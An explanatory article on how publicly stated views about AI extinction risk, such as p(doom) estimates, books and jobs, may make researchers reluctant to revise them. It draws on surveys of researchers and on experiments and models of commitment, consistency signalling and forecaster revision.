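# How public commitments to a view of AI risk affect researchers' willingness to change their minds

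## What does it mean for an AI researcher to be publicly committed to a view of AI risk?

In the debate among researchers, AI risk means the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Estimates of that risk run from almost nothing to near certainty. A researcher is publicly committed to a view of it when they have done something that makes the view harder to abandon, such as publishing a probability, writing a book, founding an organization or taking a job that fits the view. Many of the people who make these estimates have done so. Psychologists and historians of science have long asked whether such commitments make people slower to change their minds when the evidence changes. The question matters in practice for AI because legislators and the public rely on researchers who are already on record, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction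 in advance.

### p(doom) and timelines

A researcher's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, took the lowest and highest estimates in the range from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, gives several estimates between those two. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (October 2026) gives a higher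 one.

| Person | Estimate | Of what | Time span reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe caused by AI | none | Field, 2025 |
| Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | above 50% | human extinction | could come within a decade | IBTimes UK, October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios, from a 2025 interview |
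| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none | Axios, September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | the next decade | Axios, September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | effectively zero | existential catastrophe caused by AI | none | Field, 2025 |

Most of these people are estimating different things. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could still leave most of humanity alive, so his expectations may be nearly the same as Hubinger's, whose estimate is 10%. Hubinger's estimate also covers only ten years, while Yampolskiy's has no end date and so includes later disasters.

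Some statements are conditional or give no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios also quotes Christiano as expecting permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. The second claim gives no date, so someone who thought superintelligence was a century away could agree with it.

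The condition matters because two researchers can give the same overall p(doom) while disagreeing about both when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one gives a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does, while a colleague gives 50% and 20%. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, both have a ten-year p(doom) of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, but different news would change their minds. One person could also move from the first pair of beliefs to the second over several years, a large change on both questions, and still report 10% throughout.

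Forecasters' estimates depend heavily on conditions like this. In the polling behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe about five times higher in a world of rapid AI progress than in one of slow progress. A catastrophe counted only if it killed 10% of the world's population. Experts also disagreed about the effect of this threshold, with some expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before one that large occurred.

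Timelines have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that used a narrow milestone: an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030. The median superforecaster (a generalist with an unusually accurate record in scored forecasting tournaments) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. "AGI" is much less precise. Field defined it for respondents as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists, but a system could meet that definition and still fail at many ordinary jobs. Two people whose AGI timelines differ by ten years may just have different systems in mind.

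### What surveys of researchers find

Surveys reach researchers whom journalists seldom quote. The best-known result is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed. The survey question was broader than those headlines because it covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which includes outcomes where people survive. Field takes a more alarming figure from the same series of surveys, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

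In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability, and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

The 5% and the 3% are compatible, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, lists "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "advanced AI" (2.0%) separately from "existential risk" (3.4%). One answer could fall into as many as three categories, so these three together cover at most 9.4% of answers,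 which is about three times the headline figure but still a small minority.

O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, so it may no longer reflect what researchers think. They wrote to about 99,500 people who had written AI preprints, of whom 7.6% began the questionnaire, and 77% of the final sample worked at universities or research organizations. Staff at the leading AI companies may well think differently. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and the academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But the interviewers had invited 182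 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and referrals, so that 80% is not a reliable estimate for the field.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. Tech Brew (2025) had earlier reported a survey in which four in ten said AI should not advance as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead. Together, these results don't show that the field changed its mind, because rejecting top speed is a weaker position than wanting to slow down or stop. A researcher can also hold either position because of concerns about jobs or cybercrime, without considering extinction. To see individuals change their minds, a pollster would have to ask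 the same people the same questions again, in the same words.

The surveys are themselves disputed, and both survey teams have a public position on what researchers should be asked. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey came from an organization focused on existential risk, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The survey's leader answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. O'Donovan and colleagues present their own 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to long-term, speculative dangers.

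### Two kinds of skeptic

The word "skeptic" covers two positions, and a researcher can hold one without the other. A risk skeptic publicly holds that the chance of an AI catastrophe is very low, or that the idea is ill-founded. A capability skeptic doubts that current methods will produce very capable AI, but may still worry a good deal about other harms or about the effects of later methods. Pessimists, who think the risk of catastrophe is high, disagree with risk skeptics by definition but with capability skeptics only sometimes.

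In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. At least half of the sample must therefore have endorsed concern without endorsing current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. These answers are quickly becoming dated, as Axios describes great leaps in AI autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness for AI research in the year to September 2026.

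News of that kind challenges a capability skeptic such as François Chollet, whom Field and colleagues cite for the argument that diminishing returns or basic constraints will prevent runaway self-improvement. The same news need not worry a risk skeptic. In Field's sample, 37% believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% believed that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Someone who believes both has no reason to fear a more capable tool. To judge whether a skeptic has updated, that is, changed a view in response to evidence or argument, one first has to know whether the evidence was about AI's capabilities or its risks.

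### How researchers commit themselves

Publishing a probability is the easiest way to commit publicly to a view of AI risk. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% in a post, which anyone can now compare with a later one. Signing a statement is about as easy. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing it did not commit anyone to a probability, and someone with a p(doom) of 1% could have signed comfortably.

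A book is harder to disavow, particularly when its title states the thesis, as in Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Doubters also put their views in titles. Some who argued that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy called their newsletter *AI Snake Oil* before renaming it *AI as Normal Technology*.

When a researcher's organization is publicly committed to a view, colleagues and donors also have a stake in it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, became known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its next essay, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. That date is a policy goal, so it is not evidence of a retreat from the 2027 scenario.

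Jobs and public roles commit people in a more personal way. Hubinger's work is to make AI systems safe, and he would lose much of the reason for it if he concluded that they were never dangerous. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, and anything a director says about risk is also news about the company. A long career in AI can instead make the risk harder to accept, as the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has described in his own case. Choices about how to live can also commit people. Soares says he stopped saving for retirement because AI could cause human extinction within the next decade, according to IBTimes UK. That choice will cost him money if he is wrong, so it is evidence that he holds the belief sincerely, though not that the belief is true.

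Critics of committed researchers often fail to distinguish three influences. People who have stated a view in public may want to stay consistent and avoid the embarrassment of retracting it. People whose salary, shares or funding depend on a view have a reason to keep it even if they have never stated it. People also choose work that fits what they already believe, so the worried staff of a safety institute may all have been worried before they joined.

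### Stubborn or right

None of this shows that people who have kept the same view should have changed it. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably some eighty years before scientists neared a consensus. Anyone who stood by that estimate through the first half of the twentieth century would have looked fixed in their opinions, but would have been right to expect warming. However, people remember Arrhenius because the warming came, and many others have held on just as long to ideas that failed.

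While the outcome is open, outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart unless the person has said what would change their mind. Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that a credible forecast should include its assumptions and the observations that would alter it. A p(doom) of 10% on its own gives outsiders nothing like this to check, because it is compatible with both doom and survival.

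## How does stating a view in public make it harder to change?

Suppose a researcher published a p(doom) of 40% three years ago and has since read evidence that should lower it to 20%. If the researcher still says 40%, they may have discounted the evidence and still believe 40%, or they may now believe 20% and prefer not to say so. Outsiders can't tell which from the public number. An anonymous survey might reveal the 20%, but a researcher who sincerely believes 40% would give the same answer as in public. Psychologists have mostly studied how commitment affects beliefs, while economists have modeled why people would misreport their beliefs.

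### When the belief itself moves less

In 1957, Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A researcher who has told audiences for years that AI will probably kill everyone, and then hears a good argument that it won't, can relieve the discomfort by dropping the belief or by finding fault with the argument. Finding fault is often easier, because dropping the belief would conflict with talks the researcher can't take back. A skeptic who has spent years calling such fears science fiction is in the same position.

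People may also want to avoid contradicting what they said before, because they like to think of themselves as consistent or want others to see them that way. This desire can have the same effect as dissonance, and the two are hard to tell apart in experiments.

The economists Falk and Zimmermann found in *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018) that people who wrote down an estimate before getting more information gave substantially less accurate final estimates. Their earlier working paper, *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), describes an experiment of this kind. Students at the University of Bonn guessed how many peas were in a bowl, which held 3,000, and earned up to €10 for accuracy. In one group, 28 students wrote down a guess, and an experimenter came over to record it. The 26 students in the other group looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone was then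 told that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. The first group could then revise their guesses, and the second group gave theirs for the first time.

Only five of the 28 first guesses were closer to the true number, 3,000, than the hint of 2,615, so most of the students who had committed themselves could have earned more by moving toward the hint. Many hardly moved. About 28% of the committed group's final guesses were within 300 of the hint, compared with 54% in the other group. On average, the committed group's final guesses were 512 peas further from the truth, an extra error of about 17% of the true number. The difference was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 54 students and their guesses ranged from 500 to 5,800.

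In 2011 Falk and Zimmermann explained the result mainly by reputation. A student who changed a recorded guess would reveal an inconsistency to the experimenter, while a student who had written nothing could follow the hint without anyone noticing. They doubted that dissonance caused the result, since both groups had presumably formed some belief before the hint arrived and should have felt the same discomfort. That argument is not very strong, because looking at a bowl may leave someone with only a vague impression of a few thousand peas, which 2,615 doesn't contradict, whereas writing down 4,500 gives them a specific number to defend. Falk and Zimmermann also acknowledge in the working paper that when people judge themselves, they may give more weight to beliefs they have stated.

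By 2018, Falk and Zimmermann had concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explained their findings well. If they are right, a researcher may become attached to an estimate just by writing it down, even without critics or followers.

A 1955 experiment by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard supports this. They asked people to compare the lengths of lines while the rest of a group gave wrong answers. Some participants first wrote their own judgment on a pad that they then wiped clean, others on a sheet they would throw away, and others on a signed sheet they would hand to the experimenter. Writing an answer on paper made people much less likely to follow the group, even when nobody else would see the sheet. This made them more accurate, because the group was wrong. Commitment makes people resist good evidence as well as bad, so its effect on accuracy depends on what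 they hear afterward.

Other explanations don't involve a desire for consistency. One is anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their later estimates toward it. Falk and Zimmermann point out that the classic anchoring experiments used random numbers, while their students had produced their own, but a person's own number could also act as an anchor. Another explanation is lack of effort. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) gave people data on more and more variables. Participants' final ideas about what predicted what still depended heavily on their first ones, but this was clear only among those who spent less time revising than they had spent at the start. A busy public figure may similarly keep an old p(doom) because they haven't taken the time to work it out again.

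Even statements made with nothing at stake can influence later choices. In another of Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, 32 students answered a hypothetical question about how much of €15 they would give to charity, as part of a longer questionnaire. Their average answer was €4.27. They didn't know that a real choice would follow, and nobody later reminded them of their answers. When they received real money, about two-thirds gave exactly the amount they had named, and the average gift was €5.38. Another 32 students, who had never seen the question, gave an average of €7.63.

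Stating a general principle can have a similar effect. In one group of students, 92% agreed that a particular murderer should stay in prison for life. Among students who had first said whether even dangerous criminals deserve a second chance, 68% agreed. This result is harder to interpret, because the first question may just have made them think about mercy. But it suggests that signing a broadly worded statement about AI, which takes almost no effort, could affect how a researcher later answers a more specific question.

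Precise commitments may also be harder to change. *Belief updating in decision-variable space* reports that when people choose among finer-grained options, their later choices are drawn more strongly toward their earlier ones. If this holds outside simple decision tasks, a researcher who has published an estimate of "15%" may find it harder to move than one who has called the risk "serious". However, nobody in these experiments had a career that depended on the answer, and the students in the peas experiment had no arguments for their first guesses. AI researchers usually have arguments for their views, and these can be a good reason to resist changing their minds over a single piece of contrary evidence.

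### When the belief moves and the report does not

A person can also accept new evidence without saying so. Economists explain this with signaling, in which people act partly to influence what others believe about them. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, Falk and Zimmermann (2017) argue that skilled people tend to be more consistent, so observers value consistency, and even unskilled people have a reason to act consistently.

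An experiment in the 2011 working paper shows how this can happen. Students estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. In one version, other students then chose which of two estimators to hire for a third task, knowing only the gap between each estimator's two estimates. Three-quarters of them hired the one with the smaller gap. The estimators anticipated this preference, and each estimator's two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a version in which nobody was hiring.

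When nobody was hiring, the students with smaller gaps were better estimators. Once consistency could get them hired, the gap was no longer a reliable sign of accuracy, because the weaker estimators had learned to look like the stronger ones.

A made-up example shows why even sensible observers would hold a change of mind against an expert. In it, 2,000 experts, half of them skilled, answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start. Each expert first receives a private piece of evidence, or signal, that is right 80% of the time for the skilled experts and 55% of the time for the rest. Everyone later receives a second signal that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of those in the first. The experts honestly report whichever answer they now think more likely.

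When the two signals conflict, every expert should switch to the second. A skilled expert's first signal is wrong and the second right 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% of the time, so the second signal is right in 18/26 = 69% of conflicts. For a less skilled expert, the figures are 0.45 × 0.90 = 40.5% and 0.55 × 0.10 = 5.5%, so the second signal is right in 40.5/46 = 88% of conflicts. The 2,000 experts divide up as follows:

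| First answer | Second answer | Skilled experts | Less skilled experts | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 720 | 495 | 59% |
| wrong | right | 180 | 405 | 31% |
| right | wrong | 80 | 55 | 59% |
| wrong | wrong | 20 | 45 | 31% |

Observers who don't yet know the right answer can see only whether an expert changed position. The middle two rows show the experts who did, of whom 180 + 80 = 260 are skilled and 405 + 55 = 460 are less skilled. An expert who reverses therefore has a 260/720 = 36% chance of being skilled. Those who kept their answer include 720 + 20 = 740 skilled and 495 + 45 = 540 less skilled experts, so their chance of being skilled is 740/1,280 = 58%. Yet 180 + 405 = 585 of the 720 reversals, or 81%, end at the right answer.

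The observers are right to treat a correction as a sign of lower skill, because skilled experts are more often right the first time and have less to correct. But this gives any expert who wants to look skilled a reason to hide the second signal, because hiding it raises their rating from 36% to 58%. If all 2,000 experts hid it, their final answers would be right only as often as their first signals, which is 67.5% of the time instead of 90%. Observers who realized this would learn nothing from an expert's consistency and would rate everyone at 50%.

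Experts might go on hiding the signal even then, if observers took any reversal as proof of weakness. Falk and Zimmermann work out when this happens in a simpler model, where strong experts know the answer for certain and only weak ones ever have a reason to change. Let α be the share of experts who are strong, and β the value a weak expert puts on a reputation for strength, compared with a value of 1 for being right. Let *l* be the probability the weak expert now gives to their old answer. The expert repeats the old answer if

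αβ ≥ 1 − 2*l*.

The left side is what the expert's reputation gains from repeating the answer. The right side is the loss in accuracy, since the chance of being right falls from 1 − *l* to *l*. Suppose half of all experts are strong. An expert who now gives the old answer a 20% chance of being right will repeat it only if β is at least 1.2, meaning that they care more about looking strong than about being right, while one who gives it a 45% chance will repeat it if β is at least 0.2. So in the model, people with an ordinary concern for their reputation will hide small changes of mind and admit large ones.

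Reputation can also push people to change too much. *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Li, 2005) summarizes a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which managers adjust their investments as information comes in, and the market judges how good their information is by the size of each adjustment. Early in a career, a large adjustment suggests that a manager has good information, so managers exaggerate. Later, a large adjustment mainly reveals past errors, so managers adjust too little. If AI researchers behave the same way, newcomers will overstate how much their views differ from the accepted ones, and established researchers will understate how much their own views have changed.

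### When a change of mind is a sign of ability

In the example above, everyone's second signal was equally good, so the less skilled experts had improved more. Li considers what happens when the able experts improve faster. An able expert's first signal is right with probability *p*₀ and the second with probability *p*₁. A weaker expert's first signal is no better than a coin flip, and the second is right with probability *r*. The able expert improves faster if

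(1 − *r*)/*r* ≥ *p*₀(1 − *p*₁) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₀)].

The left side of the condition is the odds that a weaker expert's second signal is the wrong one when the two signals conflict, and the right side is the same odds for an able expert. When the condition holds, able experts have more reason than weaker ones to trust new evidence over old. The 2,000 experts don't meet it, because the odds are 5.5/40.5 = 0.14 for the weaker experts and 8/18 = 0.44 for the able ones.

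Even where the condition holds, able experts may still change their minds less often because they make fewer early mistakes. A reversal becomes a sign of ability only if weaker experts also hide enough of their own changes of mind. Suppose able experts are right 80% of the time at first and 95% later, while weaker ones go from 50% to 70%. The able experts reverse 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 23% of the time. The weaker ones get conflicting signals half the time, so they reverse about twice as often if they are honest. Their rate falls below 23% only if they hide more than 54% of these conflicts. When weaker experts start at 50%, the share they must hide is (2*p*₀ − 1)(2*p*₁ − 1), where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the able experts' chances of being right at first and later.

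Weaker experts may well hide many of their changes of mind if the rewards for being thought excellent are far larger than the rewards for being thought good. Repeating the first answer is then a gamble, because experts who turn out to have been right all along get the best reputation and those who were wrong all along get the worst. Able experts have less reason to take the gamble because they trust their second signal more. Li writes in an earlier version, *Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems* (2003), that admitting an early mistake takes a lot of confidence in how much one's information has improved. Li expects observers to value changes of mind most where a wrong decision would be extremely damaging, as in wars and major economic reforms.

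Observers can judge experts much better once they know the right answer. If Li's condition holds and the experts have been honest, observers give the highest rating to an expert who was right both times, followed by one who moved to the right answer, one who moved away from it, and one who was wrong both times. An expert who corrected an error is therefore now rated above one who repeated it. For the 2,000 experts, the rating would depend only on the first answer, at 59% if it was right and 31% if it was wrong, as the last column of the table shows. Those who started out wrong couldn't improve their rating by switching, but they would no longer gain by refusing to switch.

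Experts who expect observers to learn the truth may still hide their second thoughts. In one of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is able. Weaker experts get a first signal that is no better than a coin flip, and a later one that is right 90% of the time. When the second signal contradicts the first, they still repeat their first answer about half the time, because an able expert would very probably have been right from the start.

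### What happened in the laboratory

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018) tested whether people misreport evidence to seem well informed. A computer drew a ball with a colored shell and a hidden colored core. The shell's color matched the core's if the ball came from an informative urn, and was unrelated to it if the ball came from an uninformative one. A participant playing an expert saw only the shell and reported a color to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the urn had been informative. The higher the estimate, the more money the expert earned.

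Blue cores were always more common, making up either 60% or 80% of the balls. An expert who saw an orange shell could report it truthfully or claim that it was blue. With 80% blue cores, the informative urn had only two orange shells among its ten balls, while the uninformative one had five. If the expert saw orange, the probability that the urn was informative was therefore only 2/7, or 29%. Someone whose evidence contradicts what everyone expects has the same problem, because the evidence itself is a reason to doubt that they are well informed.

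The theory predicts that experts will be more honest when the answer is more uncertain, and they were. When the evaluator was a computer that took every report as truthful, experts chose to report honestly 65% of the time if 60% of the cores were blue, and 34% of the time if 80% were blue. With human evaluators the difference was smaller, at 49% and 37%.

But about a third of the experts' plans were honest, although the theory also predicts that nobody will report an orange shell when 80% of the cores are blue. Among experts facing human evaluators, 30% were honest most of the time in both conditions, even though honesty cost them money with 80% blue cores. Another 41% mostly misreported in both, and 15% were mostly honest with 60% blue cores but mostly misreported with 80%. The theory allows either of these last two patterns, because with 60% blue cores an expert's best choice depends on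 how honest the evaluator expects experts to be. The journal version of *Looking into Crystal Balls* puts more weight on the misreporting, which it calls pervasive even where honesty could have been a stable strategy.

The evaluators didn't behave as predicted either. In the condition with 80% blue cores, when an expert had reported blue but the core was orange, evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average. Meloso and colleagues calculate that it should have been 44%, given how often experts misreported. By punishing errors too harshly, the evaluators made misreporting less profitable.

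In each of a session's 64 rounds, participants made a single report about a new ball, so nobody had an earlier statement about the same ball to defend. The results are good evidence that people adjust what they say to look competent, and that many refuse to, but they don't show how often people hide a change of mind. Researchers have used surveys to study more directly what scientists lose by admitting an error.

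### Which assumptions fit AI risk

Stock analysts soon find out whether a forecast was right, but anyone who has published a p(doom) may wait decades, and after an extinction nobody would be left to rate the forecasters. Li notes that people judging political reforms or risky medical procedures may also have to wait a long time for the truth, with only the experts' reports to rely on in the meantime. Observers of the AI debate are usually in that position, so the gap between 36% and 58% fits their situation better than the last column of the table does.

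The models suggest that researchers will admit changing their timelines more readily than changing their p(doom), because people can soon check who was right about timelines. For example, a forecast that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 will turn out right or wrong within a few years. This is only a prediction, and none of these experiments tested AI researchers.

The models also assume that the right answer stays the same, whereas the risk from AI can rise or fall as companies build new systems and governments respond. Such changes should make it easier for researchers to revise their views. Falk and Zimmermann observe that when circumstances have clearly changed, sticking to an old position can look rigid or even stupid, which is why politicians work hard to explain what has changed since they last spoke. A researcher who lowers a p(doom) because governments have passed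 good laws isn't admitting to a mistake. But a researcher who was simply wrong could give the same explanation, and observers may be unable to tell the difference.

Not everyone agrees that the newer evidence is better, either. It comes from more capable systems, which should make it more relevant to superintelligence, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. If the second signal is no more reliable than the first, Li's model has an equilibrium in which every expert repeats the first answer, making the second report uninformative. It is also hard to check whether a change of mind signals ability here. That depends on whether the ablest researchers are learning faster than the others, and there is no record of settled extinction forecasts to show who the ablest are.

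A probability is also easier to adjust than a yes-or-no answer. Someone who goes from 20% to 17% has not contradicted themselves, and an honest forecaster should make many such small changes. The models fit better when the public position is a flat assertion, such as a book title's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, or a statement that the whole idea is nonsense.

Finally, reputation may influence which claims researchers make. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, model experts who choose between risky advice that can visibly fail and safe advice whose result reveals little. If observers learn more about a highly regarded expert from a failure than from a success, experts with better reputations give risky advice less often, though they are right more often when they do. For the same reason, a famous AI researcher might avoid predicting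 a specific event by a given year and instead warn of a grave risk without giving a date, since no later event could force them to retract that warning.

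## Do experts in other fields cling to positions they have published?

Stock analysts publish dated forecasts of a company's earnings, for each quarter and for the full year, and the company announces its actual earnings every three months. Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, used these forecasts to test whether people who have taken an unusual position respond less to evidence against it. Their data cover 6,202 analysts from January 1990 to March 2008 and include 130,499 pairs of full-year forecasts. In each pair, the same analyst made one forecast for a company before a quarterly announcement and another after it.

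### Analysts who were wrong on their own

Beshears and Milkman illustrate the problem with two imaginary analysts. The median forecast for a company's first-quarter earnings is $1.00 per share. Analyst A forecasts $1.10 for the quarter and $4.40 for the year, while analyst B agrees with the median and forecasts $4.00 for the year. The company then reports $0.90. Analyst A cuts the full-year forecast by 21 cents, to $4.19, but 20 cents of that is the first-quarter miss, so A has lowered the forecast for the rest of the year by only one cent. Analyst B cuts the full-year forecast by 16 cents, to $3.84, of which ten cents is the miss and six cents is a lower forecast for the rest of the year.

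Beshears and Milkman classed an analyst as extreme and wrong if their quarterly forecast was on the opposite side of the median forecast from the reported earnings. They measured how extreme it was in standard deviations from the median. They compared each analyst's revisions for a given company with one another and controlled for the size of the forecast error, since a bigger error calls for a bigger revision. For every extra 0.1% of the share price by which earnings differed from the forecast, an analyst at the median moved the full-year forecast by 0.057%. An analyst one standard deviation from the median on the wrong side moved it by 0.038%, about a third less. Analysts who had been too pessimistic underreacted in roughly the same proportion as those who had been too optimistic, and years of experience made no significant difference.

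When Beshears and Milkman recalculated the outliers' forecasts with the extra stubbornness taken out, the new ones were closer on average to what the companies eventually earned. This is evidence against the idea that the outliers held firm because they knew something their colleagues didn't, since holding firm should then have made them more accurate. The outliers would have been most accurate if they had reacted slightly more than the median analysts did.

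In the signaling models, people hold firm because they are rewarded for it, but analysts seem to be penalized slightly. Each year, clients of brokerage firms choose about 380 analysts for a list published by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, and analysts on the list tend to be paid more. Those who stuck to wrong, extreme forecasts were less likely to appear on it. For a typical analyst who had never been on the list, a one-standard-deviation increase in this stubbornness lowered the chance from 4.0% to 3.7%. The penalty was about the same when the forecast an analyst stuck to later turned out to be the better one. The effect is small, and Beshears and Milkman call this part of their work exploratory. After accounting for stubbornness, they also found that analysts who often held extreme views did better with clients, even when the views were wrong, which suggests that clients like bold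 forecasts but dislike it when analysts refuse to revise them.

That leaves several psychological explanations, including a need to justify past decisions, anchoring on the old number, and too much faith in one's own research. The data can't distinguish between them. They also don't show the effect of publication itself, because every analyst in the sample had published a forecast.

Beshears and Milkman also review field studies that are more informative about personal responsibility. One followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that a change of executives predicted when a bank would write off bad loans, but not the reverse. New managers apparently found it easier to admit that their predecessors' loans had failed. In another, supervisors who had supported hiring or promoting someone later rated that person's work more favorably than other supervisors did.

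### How accurate forecasters revise

If underreacting makes forecasts less accurate, the best forecasters should revise differently from the rest. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), examined this in a forecasting tournament that drew over 400,000 predictions about world politics from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities and could change them whenever they liked. The main analysis covers 515 people and 481 questions, half of which closed within 81 days.

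The tournament graded forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. Giving the correct answer 90% scores 0.02, 50% scores 0.5, and 10% scores 1.62. Atanasov and colleagues measured people's habits on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half. A forecaster with average habits and no training would have scored 0.36. The table gives the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the others stay the same.

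| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision, in percentage points | 10 | 0.33 | 31 | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that restated the previous one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. Superforecasters submitted 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points on average, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample. Less skilled forecasters tended to restate their first judgment or to make rare, large revisions. Restating was less closely linked to accuracy than the frequency or size of changes, and the link disappeared among superforecasters.

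Forecasters who made small revisions had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often started out no more accurate than anyone else but improved over time. A researcher whose p(doom) has moved only a few points in five years may therefore have started with a good estimate. The number of revisions over those years would be more revealing than their total size.

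These forecasters had almost nothing to lose by changing their minds, because they didn't see one another's predictions and their gift certificates didn't depend on accuracy. The results therefore describe people who revised their predictions well when they had little public commitment to overcome.

Atanasov and colleagues suggest using small, frequent revisions to identify skilled forecasters when the outcome is far off, giving disruptive technologies as an example. The method could be applied to AI risk, but researchers could fake the revisions. In Falk and Zimmermann's hiring experiment, weaker estimators imitated consistency once it could get them hired. These revisions would be just as easy to imitate, since anyone can move a p(doom) from 20% to 19% and back again.

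### What political experts said about their failures

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and one of the tournament's researchers, had earlier spent 20 years collecting 82,361 probability estimates from political experts. David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that 15% of the events these experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not.

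Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their views after such failures. He asked them beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. These answers, together with an expert's initial confidence in their own view, determine how much that confidence should change after the outcome. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in their own view, and says that a government has a 20% chance of falling if that view is right and a 60% chance if the rival view is. If the government falls, the expert's confidence should drop to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%. When the outcome favoured the rival view, experts generally lowered their confidence by less than their earlier answers implied.

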